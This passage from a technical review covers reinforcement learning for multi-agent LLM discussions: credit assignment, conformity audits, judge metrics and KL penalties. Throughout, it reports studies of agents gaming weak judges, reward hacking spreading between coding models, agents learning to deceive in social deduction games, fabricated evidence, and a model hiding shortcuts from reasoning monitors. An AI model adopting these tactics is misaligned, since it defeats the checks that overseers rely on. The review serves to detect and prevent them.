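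The C3 method replaces one message with another that the same agent might have written, then reruns the rest of the discussion. Suppose a planner writes two plans for the same problem, and a second agent attempts each plan four times. If the first plan leads to three right answers and the second to one, the first earns 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 and the second earns −0.5. This works only if the developer can restore everything that affects the later agents, including their memory and the results of any tools they used.

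Chen and colleagues trained a pair of agents based on Qwen3-4B in this way, with the same number of runs per problem for each method. C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% when every message shared one score and 69.3% when a trained model predicted the value of each message. These scores are averages over five training runs, with responses limited to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 improved on the starting model by an average of only 2.3 points across four tests, so its advantage may be smaller when agents can write longer responses.

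The credit also becomes less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the reruns into two halves, ranked the opening messages using each half, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. In the ten-agent chain, the opening message affected the result so little that the ranking was almost random. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 survey, adds that such estimates take more computation as messages become longer and more numerous.

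A developer might try to avoid this problem by rewarding only the agent that completes the task. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) tested this in a cooking game where one agent supplies ingredients and another uses them. When the supplier lost its share of the credit, cooperation disappeared and the average return fell by more than 65, to 0.4. The agents were not holding a discussion, but an agent in a discussion could similarly stop asking good questions if only the agents that answer them are rewarded.

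### Influence on the listener and influence on the answer

Counterfactual credit depends on which outcome the developer compares. In an early and widely cited method, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what other agents did. The reward for agent k's message m is

Σ_j KL[ P(action of j | m) ‖ P(action of j) ],

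where the sum covers the other agents, and the second probability is an average over the messages that k might have sent. Suppose a listener would otherwise choose between the right answer Y and the wrong answer X with equal probability. A message that raises the probability of Y to 0.9 earns 0.37, and so does one that raises the probability of X to 0.9.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may influence one another in uncooperative ways. They argue that messages avoid this problem, because a listener trained only on its own success at the task can learn to ignore messages that don't help. The influence reward improved cooperation in their games, which used simple symbols instead of language. But the argument requires a listener that learns from a true reward, so it fails for listeners with fixed weights and for listeners that conform or earn a reward for agreeing.

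Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, show that a model can learn such influence. In one game, a model played a character who wins by protecting a hidden werewolf. It earned a reward when the other players, whose weights were fixed, voted for an innocent player of its choice. For the model that learned most, the share of votes going to its chosen target rose by 28.7% and its team's win rate by 48.0%, while other models improved much less. This is not reward hacking, because the character is supposed to mislead people, but a developer who rewarded influence in an ordinary discussion would be reinforcing the same skill. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tested frontier models and also found a significant ability to persuade, deceive and coerce other agents.

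An honest agent can also do harm if it is influential when it is wrong. In a separate test without training, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues told the innocent players to plan how to influence others, and Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 21% to 12%. When they also told the players to work out who the werewolves were, the win rate rose to 34%.

The influence reward in the repaired version of ReMA has a related weakness. It measures how much a message affects the next one, so an agent could raise it by asking its partner to begin with a list of prime numbers, regardless of the problem. The reward's low weight limits this incentive when discussions differ in outcome. But when every discussion in a group earns the same outcome reward, only influence and restarts can make their total rewards differ.

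A safer reward measures influence on the correct outcome, as MAPoRL does when it credits a message with the verifier's scores for later answers. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the true answer itself. Their agents played a version of *Among Us*, in which crewmates try to identify an impostor. After each message, the speaker's reward was

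r = B_after − B_before,

where B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true impostor. Turning the others against an innocent player therefore lowers the reward.

With this reward for speaking and direct training in identifying the impostor, the crewmates won about twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the direct training.

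The crewmates also made up evidence against the real impostor, because false evidence that persuades others of the right answer earns as much reward as true evidence. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, since only the impostor did. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate's weights fixed, so that the others could not rely on every crewmate staying silent.

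### Dividing a weak judge's reward

When the outcome is a judge's score, counterfactual credit rewards agents for raising that score, which may not improve the answer. Andrew Park's *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford course project, tested whether the rule for dividing a judge's reward changes how much a team games that reward. Three agents based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model discussed programming problems. A 3-billion-parameter model scored their work without seeing the tests that determined whether the code was correct.

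The project compared the judge's average score with the share of programs that passed the tests, using 50 new problems and five training runs per rule.

| Rule | Judge's score | Passed the tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Team, shared reward | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Team, separate grade for each agent | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

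Counterfactual credit produced the smallest gap and the largest number of correct programs. Free-riding does not seem to explain the difference. When Park replaced one trained agent with the original model, the judge's score for the team barely changed under any of the three rules.

Smaller updates may explain it instead. Park multiplied each agent's credit by the team's advantage. Counterfactual credits are usually much smaller than full rewards, so agents trained on them may have changed less and had less opportunity to learn to game the judge. They did learn something, since their pass rate on the training problems rose by 0.13. But without results for the untrained team, it is unclear whether training closed the gap or the gap was small from the start.

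Multiplying an agent's counterfactual credit by the discussion's advantage can also reverse an update. If an agent's message lowers the judge's score by 0.2 in a discussion with an advantage of −1, the product is +0.2, and training reinforces the harmful message. A fairer test would use the counterfactual credit as the advantage, as C3 does, and match how far each policy moves from its starting point.

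### Gaming that passes between agents

An agent that finds a flaw in the scoring can earn a lot of counterfactual credit. If its contribution raises a program's score from 0 to 1 without making the program correct, the agent receives the full reward because it did cause the increase. Other agents may then copy what it did.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* measured this copying in models that had received no such training. Each model saw five programs by a smaller model that had learned to game its tests, then wrote code for a new problem. When the programs came from one of these smaller models, Claude Opus 4.7 gamed the tests in 73.6% of its programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 73.0%, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.5. Most open models also stayed near zero, in some cases perhaps because they couldn't reproduce the method. GPT-5.5 gamed the tests more often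 when its first attempt failed and it received feedback, doing so in 14.5% or 24.9% of those cases, depending on how many programs it had seen.

The study also derives a condition for gaming to spread along a chain of agents, each of which learns from the previous agent's passing programs. When gaming is rare, each step multiplies its share of those programs by about

R = kθ/u,

where k is the number of programs each agent sees, θ is the chance that it copies the gaming after seeing one example, and u is its chance of solving the problem honestly when it sees none. With k at 5 and u at 0.5, gaming spreads if θ is above 10%. If u is 0.9, θ has to exceed 18%, because honest solutions crowd out the others. Gaming is therefore more likely to spread on hard problems, and in some experiments it continued to grow there after the original source had left.

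Several models acting as coordinators gave more tasks to the agent that gamed its tests than to an untrained copy of it, because its record of passing made it look reliable. They did this even though they did not game the tests themselves.

Every code-reviewing model added to a team of a planner and a coder reduced the number of gamed programs the team delivered, in several cases to nearly zero. But the strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions, and most reviewers accepted more gamed programs when they could see that the original tests had passed.

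## Checking whether agreement and criticism are real

A rising reward may mean that the agents are reasoning better together, or only that they have learned to raise the score. To find out which, a developer can measure the agents before training, repeat the measurements during it, and run discussions with one part changed. The measurements before training matter because language models often defer to one another even when no reward has encouraged it.

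### Measuring the untrained agents

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, sorted discussions into four states: unanimous and right, unanimous and wrong, split with at least one agent right, and split with none right. They looked at discussions that began split with at least one agent right, and counted how many ended without every agent right. This happened in 86% of such discussions between pairs of Llama 3.3 70B agents on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and in 32% of those among groups of three Qwen3-32B agents on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

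Yao and colleagues call this disagreement collapse, but their measure also counts discussions that end with the agents still split. A group that defers to a wrong answer can therefore have the same rate as a group whose agents never change their answers. A developer should report the four final states separately.

They also asked GPT-5-mini to score how far each agent echoed the others instead of reasoning independently. On CommonsenseQA, this score correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned right answers. But they prompted GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, so the two measures partly count the same events.

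Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared each team's vote before discussion with its vote after two rounds. They built ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On CommonsenseQA, every team scored lower after the discussion, though several drops were within the margin of error. On MMLU, a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%, while a team with one agent from each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4%.

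Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues also told the agents to maximise a payoff that depended only on correct answers, but this did not significantly reduce the harmful changes.

Neither set of results shows what the agents would have done if asked only to think again. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) included a control for this in *The Cost of Consensus*. Ten copies of a small model answered each question, then revised their answers in two further rounds. In the debate, each agent saw the reasoning of the other nine. In the rethinking control, each agent saw only its own previous answer, and in a second control it saw reasoning about unrelated problems. The table gives the accuracy of the final vote.

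| Model and questions | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic subjects | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |

Debate came last in every row, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. The controls show that Qwen and Ministral failed in different ways. On the academic questions, 90.1% of Qwen agents gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after working alone. Debate produced more agreement and lower accuracy, which is the pattern conformity would produce.

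Agreement among Ministral's agents fell from 55.2% to 42.3% after debate, and agents that had a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time. Much of the loss also appeared when agents read about unrelated problems, so the extra text itself seems to have disrupted their reasoning. A reward that discouraged conformity would not fix that.

### Separating conformity, persuasion and instability

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five GPT-4o agents independently answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. When they disagreed on a question, each agent answered it again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. This produced 5,200 cases, each consisting of one agent and one question. The agents' initial accuracy on these questions was 36.9%.

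| What the agent saw before answering again | Changed its answer | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own answer | 37.0% | 42.2% |
| The other agents' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% |
| The other agents' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% |

More than a third of the answers changed without any outside influence. A developer who counted every change as conformity would therefore greatly overestimate it.

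Hao and colleagues counted a case as conformity if the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but adopted another agent's answer after seeing the answers without reasoning. This happened in 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone. In another 487 cases, the agent kept its answer under both conditions and adopted another agent's answer only after reading the reasoning, which is consistent with persuasion.

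| Direction of change | Conformity | After reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 349 | 146 |
| Right to wrong | 295 | 166 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 316 | 175 |

Conformity did slightly more good than harm, because another agent's answer is evidence even without an argument. Changes that required an argument, shown in the last column, were slightly harmful on balance. But that column includes only cases where the agent had already resisted the bare answers, so the two columns cover different kinds of question.

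Some of these changes were random. On GPQA, when the researchers asked the model the same question three times under identical conditions, 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed. An audit can reduce this problem by repeating each condition several times and comparing how often the agent gives each answer.

The gains for individual agents did not improve the group's decision. Across all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 77.35% of the time both after the agents reconsidered alone and after they read one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong, and the whole procedure used 57% more tokens.

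Hao and colleagues tried to reduce conformity with a prompt that encouraged independence in the 20% of cases where an agent was most likely to switch. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. A lower conformity rate is therefore not evidence of improvement unless harmful switches fall by more than helpful ones.

The baseline also depends on the model and the prompt. When reconsidering alone on MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. On GPQA, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A developer needs to measure the baseline on the model about to be trained and keep the prompt wording fixed for every later checkpoint.

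### Checks to repeat during training

Each of the following checks can miss a failure that another would find.

| Check | Failure it can reveal | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on anchor questions, plotted beside the reward | The reward rises while the answers stall or get worse | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, or gaming only on questions that do not look like anchors |
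| Accuracy when the agents are unanimous | Agreement becomes weaker evidence | Errors that the agents already shared before training |
| Right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes | Discussion spoils more answers than it corrects | Agents start with the same wrong answer, so nobody changes |
| Objections to right and wrong work | The critic objects to everything | Invented objections to work that happens to be wrong |
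| Removing a turn | A message contributes nothing | A message changes the verdict for a bad reason |
| Replacing a partner with an earlier checkpoint | A habit works only between agents that trained together | A trick works on the judge whoever the partner is |
| Planting a false answer from another agent | Agents defer to wrong answers | Agents ignore everyone, including those who are right |

Recording the agents' opening answers to anchor questions, as well as the final answer, helps show where a problem arises. If both get worse, training has changed what the agents answer before the discussion starts. If only the final answer gets worse, the problem is in the discussion.

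Accuracy on unanimous questions is harder to interpret, because the set of questions changes as agreement spreads. Suppose that, before training, the agents are unanimous on 40 of 100 anchor questions and right on 36 of those, or 90%. Later, they are unanimous on 80 and right on 60, or 75%. If the 80 include the original 40, and the agents are still right on the same 36, they are right on 24 of the 40 newly unanimous questions. The developer should compare that with how accurate the agents' votes on the same 40 questions were before training.

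If the earlier votes were also right on 24, the answers are no worse, but the agents' disagreement no longer marks those questions as doubtful. If the earlier votes were right on 30, training has also made the answers worse. For a similar reason, *TRACE* (2026) treats consensus between correlated agents as weak evidence, and values an extra agent by how much it reduces the correlation.

Changes of answer are easier to interpret as counts than as rates, because agents that are usually right have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. In the debates on academic questions, Qwen agents abandoned 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe this as constructive on balance, but at an accuracy of 60%, close to that of the Qwen agents, these rates mean 7.7 right answers lost and 7.6 gained per 100 answers.

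The number of discussions that begin with a disagreement also matters. If training collapses the policy onto a single answer, harmful changes fall to zero because the agents never disagree. Useful corrections also depend on the opportunity to make them. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, among agents that started with a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone, 49% had no other agent with the right answer to learn from.

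A developer may also want to measure how often at least one agent has the right answer but the group votes for a wrong one. Among Ministral agents on the academic questions, at least one agent was right 81.0% of the time after debate, while the vote was right only 62.0% of the time. This gap exaggerates the problem on multiple-choice questions, because if ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time.

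The most useful way to check a critic is to compare how often it objects to right and wrong solutions. Suppose a critic objects to 90% of wrong solutions and 20% of right ones early in training, and to 98% and 95% later. It now catches more errors, but an objection is almost no evidence that the solution is wrong.

A stricter version uses pairs of solutions that differ only in one altered line, and checks whether the critic's objection identifies that line. This can expose a critic that objects to a wrong solution for an invented reason. Someone still has to read the objections to solutions with correct answers, because some may point to real gaps in the reasoning.

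### Changing one part of the discussion

Removing a turn tests whether it affected the result. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from debates between untrained models and found no measurable change in the judge's performance, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. If the judge's verdicts are at least as accurate without a critique, the developer has little reason to keep rewarding it. A similar test, used in the work on free-riding, blocks a model's attention to a message but leaves the rest of the conversation in place.

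Replacing a partner tests whether a skill depends on who else is in the discussion. The developer can run three pairs of agents: two from the current checkpoint, two from an earlier one, and one from each. Suppose the current agents agree on 95% of questions, the earlier ones on 60%, and the mixed pair on 62%, while accuracy is the same for all three pairs. The extra agreement comes from a convention that the current agents share, because better knowledge would have raised accuracy too.

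In a debate with opposed rewards, testing an agent against an earlier version of its opponent can also show progress that the ordinary win rate misses. If the generator and the critic improve at the same speed, each may keep winning half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore paired each role with opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in the run. An agent that wins more often against an old opponent has become better at winning, but it may have improved at mathematics or at fooling the judge.

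Planting a false answer is the most direct test of conformity. Hao and colleagues showed a model a correct answer, presented as its own earlier response, and then a wrong answer from one other agent. They varied what accompanied the wrong answer and measured how often the model switched to that answer.

| What accompanied the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
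| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that did not address the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o was more likely to give way when the answer came with text that only resembled reasoning, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to. All three models gave way most often when the argument was specific but wrong. The rates are higher than an ordinary discussion would produce, because the researchers selected questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. Some messages were also longer than others, so length may explain part of the effect.

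An agent that ignores every other agent would pass this test, so the developer should plant right answers as well. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues varied how many of four other agents had the right answer. GPT-4o's accuracy was 5.6% with none, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. If agents adopt more planted answers of both kinds after training, they have become more deferential, but if they adopt more of only the right ones, they have become better at judging what others tell them.

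### Measuring the judge

When a judge supplies the reward, the developer also needs to know whether its verdicts still track the truth. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues used for this purpose, combines the four possible results of a verdict in one number:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

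Suppose a developer checks 100 anchor questions before training and 100 later in the run.

| | Before training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (TP) | 50 | 52 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 10 | 35 |
| Right answers rejected (FN) | 10 | 3 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 30 | 10 |

Before training, the coefficient was (50 × 30 − 10 × 10) / √(60 × 60 × 40 × 40) = 1,400/2,400, or 0.58. Later it was (52 × 10 − 35 × 3) / √(87 × 55 × 45 × 13) = 415/1,673, or 0.25. The judge accepted 60% of answers at first and 87% later, so the reward rose while the number of right answers fell from 60 to 55. The share of accepted answers that were right fell from 83% to 60%.

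The coefficient does not show which kind of error has increased. Suppose a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 18 of 60 right answers and 2 of 40 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.31, close to the value in the first example, but the judge has become too strict rather than too lenient. The developer should therefore also report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

Checking these rates also guards against a false alarm, because the coefficient can fall even when the judge is no easier to fool. In the first example, the judge initially accepted 83% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. If the agents improved until 90 of their 100 answers were right, and the judge kept the same two rates, the coefficient would fall from 0.58 to 0.42. If the judge accepts everything, the coefficient is undefined because its denominator is zero, so a program that skips or replaces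 missing values could hide the worst failure.

### How many questions an audit needs

The fall from 60 to 55 right answers would be easy to miss with 100 questions, because the margin of error for a single measurement is almost ten percentage points in either direction. With the 1,017 questions that Bertalanič and Fortuna used for their main maths comparison, the margin is about three points.

For two checkpoints tested on separate questions, the number of questions needed per checkpoint is about

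n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 60% to 55%, it is 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,500 questions per checkpoint.

Using the same questions at both checkpoints reduces the number of questions needed, because differences in difficulty cancel. A paired test, such as McNemar's, counts only the questions whose result changed. If 10% of questions go from right to wrong and 5% go the other way, about 470 questions are enough. At 15% and 10%, accuracy falls by the same amount, but the developer needs about 780 questions because the extra changes in both directions add noise. Models that often change their answers at random therefore need larger audits.

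Repeated attempts at one question are a poor substitute for more questions. Eight attempts at each of 100 questions produce 800 results, but if any two results from the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 800 carry only as much information as about 178 independent results.

Checks that apply only to some discussions need a larger initial sample. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the agents disagreed on 21% of the questions, so an audit of 1,500 questions would include only about 320 discussions in which an agent could change its answer to match another's. If training made the agents disagree less, there would be even fewer.

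Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a developer runs independent tests on 20 checkpoints at the 5% level and nothing has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will show a change. A second set of anchor questions, used only to confirm alarms, would help the developer avoid stopping a good run by mistake.

### Reading what the agents write

The messages can help to explain a failure that the other checks have found, and on questions without an answer key they may be the main evidence available. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, developed measures for such questions, including one for domination by a single agent. It credits an agent whenever another moves towards its earlier position, then calculates

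asymmetry = 1 − H(p) / log A,

where A is the number of agents, p is each agent's share of the influence, and H is the entropy of those shares. The result is 0 if the agents have equal influence and 1 if one agent has all of it. A high value in one discussion may only mean that one agent had the best argument. But if the first speaker has nearly all the influence on hundreds of unrelated questions, the others are probably copying.

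Another measure from Pitre and colleagues is less suitable for auditing conformity. In multiple-choice discussions, it counts an agent as responsive when the agent switches to an answer with more support among the others. An agent that always joined the majority would do this at every opportunity. The measure gives less weight to switches that a model judge considers poorly justified, but an agent that conforms can usually write a plausible reason for switching. Pitre and colleagues found that their measures matched human judgements of debates better than consensus did, though people may prefer a discussion that reaches the wrong answer.

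Agents can also agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) give the example of three agents that all recommend atropine for a slow heart rate but give three mutually exclusive explanations of how it works. They compared the reasoning of agents that had agreed on answers to medical questions. On one set of questions, discussion reduced the rate of contradictions between agents from 14.4% to 5.4%, but the similarity of their reasoning also fell, from 0.801 to 0.769.

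Wang and Yang conclude that the agents appeared to agree more while reasoning less consistently. The fall in contradictions is uncertain because no two agents agreed on 14% of the questions after the discussion, and those questions dropped out of the comparison. Under the most pessimistic assumption about them, contradictions were more common than among agents that had never communicated. The fall in similarity is more certain, but it is not always a bad sign, since two agents can have different but equally good reasons. Auditors can use these scores to choose which discussions a person should read.

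A model's rating of the reasoning cannot safely replace checking the result. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026), agents discussed how to invest in simulations based on historical prices. More detailed prompts raised the average rating of their reasoning from 0.72 to 0.84, but across 210 runs the rating's correlation with total return was only 0.03. A weak correlation is not surprising, because market returns are a noisy measure of good judgement. But the prompts also asked for the same kinds of causal reasoning that the rating rewarded, so the agents could score higher by following the format.

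An agent may be more candid in the private reasoning it writes before its visible message. It might write there that it plans to accept an answer because the others have, or that the judge will not check a step. A result from Google suggests that penalising such statements can hide the behaviour instead of removing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

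That result comes from training a single model, but discussion training creates the same pressure and makes it harder to avoid. A developer can leave private reasoning out of the reward, but the judge scores the visible messages, so training shapes them directly. An agent that writes "I agree because the others do" will probably persuade a judge less often than one that gives in and invents a reason. Private reasoning may change even when it isn't scored, because the update usually reinforces it along with the successful message that follows. An admission of copying is therefore useful evidence, but if admissions become rarer during training, the developer should check whether the agents also adopt planted false answers less often.

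## Limiting how hard the reward is optimised

If an audit shows that agents are gaming their reward, a developer can change the reward or limit how hard training optimises it. Exploration bonuses, peer prediction and word limits for critics each address a particular kind of reward. General defences work with any proxy reward, but researchers have tested them mostly on single models. They may work less well on a discussion, where agents can raise the score together and often start out inclined to agree.

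### What a KL penalty prevents

With a KL penalty, training maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this has a simple form, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use to analyse reward hacking:

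π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Each possible discussion y keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward r(y).

Suppose gaming earns a reward of 1 and honest discussion earns 0.6. At the optimum, the odds of gaming against honest discussion are exp(0.4/β) times the odds under the reference policy. If gaming requires an elaborate exploit with original odds of 1 to 10,000, it becomes more likely than honest discussion only when β falls below 0.4/ln(10,000), or about 0.043. If gaming is easy agreement, with original odds of 1 to 4, it becomes more likely once β falls below 0.4/ln(4), or about 0.29.

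| β | Share of discussions that use the rare exploit | Share that end in easy agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.01% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 0.07% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 93% |
| 0.04 | 69% | More than 99.9% |

The penalty is therefore least effective against what the agents already tend to do. A β of 0.1 would almost eliminate the rare exploit, but agents inclined to agree would still have few honest discussions.

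Developers often use much weaker penalties than these. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which retrains the reward model during the run, uses a coefficient of 0.001. With that coefficient, nearly every discussion at the optimum would be gamed in both of the examples above, so the length of the run matters more than the penalty. GRPO can also weaken the penalty, because the usual formula divides the reward, but not the KL term, by the group's standard deviation. If half the discussions in a group earn 1 and half earn 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.2, and a β of 0.2 has the same effect as a β of 0.04 would have without the division.

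Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss from optimising a proxy instead of the true reward can grow exponentially with both the proxy's error and 1/β. They also show how to predict the result before training. The developer samples discussions from the reference policy, weights each by exp(r/β), and calculates the weighted average of another outcome, such as correctness. Suppose honest discussions reach the right answer 75% of the time and discussions with easy agreement do so 50% of the time. If accuracy is 70% under the reference policy, the weighted average predicts 66% at a β of 0.5 and 52% at 0.1.

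A developer could make this estimate with anchor questions before committing to a reward. The estimate would reveal the danger from easy agreement, but it would probably miss the rare exploit, because a sample of 1,000 discussions has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

### Measuring where the discussion goes

In a long discussion, small changes in each message can add up. Suppose an agent that holds the right answer has a 10% chance of giving way in each turn before training and a 20% chance afterwards. The KL divergence is only about 0.04 per turn, but the chance that the agent still holds its answer after ten turns falls from 35% to 11%.

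*Correlated Proxies* therefore recommends comparing policies by their *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a particular action there. It also replaces the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, the average of

(frequency under the trained policy / frequency under the reference policy) − 1,

taken over what the trained policy does. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy, then

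(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where each σ is a standard deviation under the reference policy.

Suppose r is 0.6 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the smallest value that allows such a rise, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.8)/0.6, or 0.33 standard deviations. If χ² is 2.25, the bound is −0.33, so the true reward may have fallen. A developer who keeps the right-hand side above zero can be sure that training has not done harm on average. The theorem does not guarantee that any policy can meet this condition, and using it requires estimating r by checking a sample of reference discussions against the truth.

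The χ² divergence penalises unusual behaviour much more strongly than KL does. If the rare exploit rises to half of all discussions, KL is 3.9 and the square root of χ², which is the quantity the method penalises, is about 50. If easy agreement rises from 20% to half, the two values are 0.22 and 0.75. Both penalties are still small for a habit that the agents already have.

The researchers tested these penalties in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes care, among others. In the diabetes simulation, a policy could give insulin doses close to the reference policy's and still produce very different blood glucose levels. Penalising differences in individual actions failed to improve on the reference policy, while penalising differences in occupancy improved on it substantially. The two penalties are equivalent for a language model that writes a single response. The researchers expect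 them to differ when models train on conversations with many turns, but did not test this. Occupancy is harder to measure, so their method trains an additional network to estimate it.

### Knowing when to stop

A developer can stop a run early without changing the reward, but has to know when the answers start to get worse. The proxy reward will not show this. In one run, Hong and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on maths problems against a fixed reward model. Around step 120, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52%, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1.

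A sudden jump like this is a good reason to inspect a run, but the developer still needs anchor questions to tell whether the answers have got worse. By the earlier formula for comparing two checkpoints, detecting a fall from 58% to 52% would take about 1,070 questions per checkpoint.

When a developer picks the checkpoint with the highest score, that score also exaggerates how good the checkpoint is. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all 60% accurate and the developer tests each on a different set of 500 questions. The best would score about 64% by luck, so the developer should test the chosen checkpoint again on fresh questions.

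Even stopping training when overall accuracy peaks is a compromise, because an agreement reward makes the policy worse on some questions while improving it on others. By then, the agents may already be confidently wrong on many questions.

### Several judges with the same weakness

A developer can average the scores of several judges so that a message that fools only one of them earns little reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking. Ensembles worked better when their reward models came from separate pretraining runs than when the models differed only in their fine-tuning. Even the better ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members shared some errors.

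Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much these shared errors matter. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

Averaging four judges with independent errors would reduce the error variance to a quarter of a single judge's. Afrin and Shihab measured panels of four reward models and found that each panel was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

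The judges' scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge scores confident messages 0.2 too high, the scores are the same as if those messages really were 0.2 better, so neither the average nor the amount of disagreement can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling them apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions. A stronger judge may not be adequate evidence, because its own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel. When Afrin and Shihab compared two such reference judges, the two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

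Ensembles still helped in their test of selection, which involved no training. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 maths problems, and judges' scores decided which to keep. Averaging five judges' scores selected a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge did on average, and the winning score overstated the solution's quality by less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores reliably improved on the plain average. Only about 37% of the problems had a correct solution to choose from, and the five-judge average chose a correct one on only 10% of all the problems.

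Using the lowest score in the panel instead of the average means that a solution has to satisfy every judge, but in a debate with opposed rewards it would also make the critic's reward easier to hack. If the generator receives the lowest score and the critic receives one minus that score, the critic has to fool only the judge that is easiest to turn against the solution.

### Retraining the source of the reward

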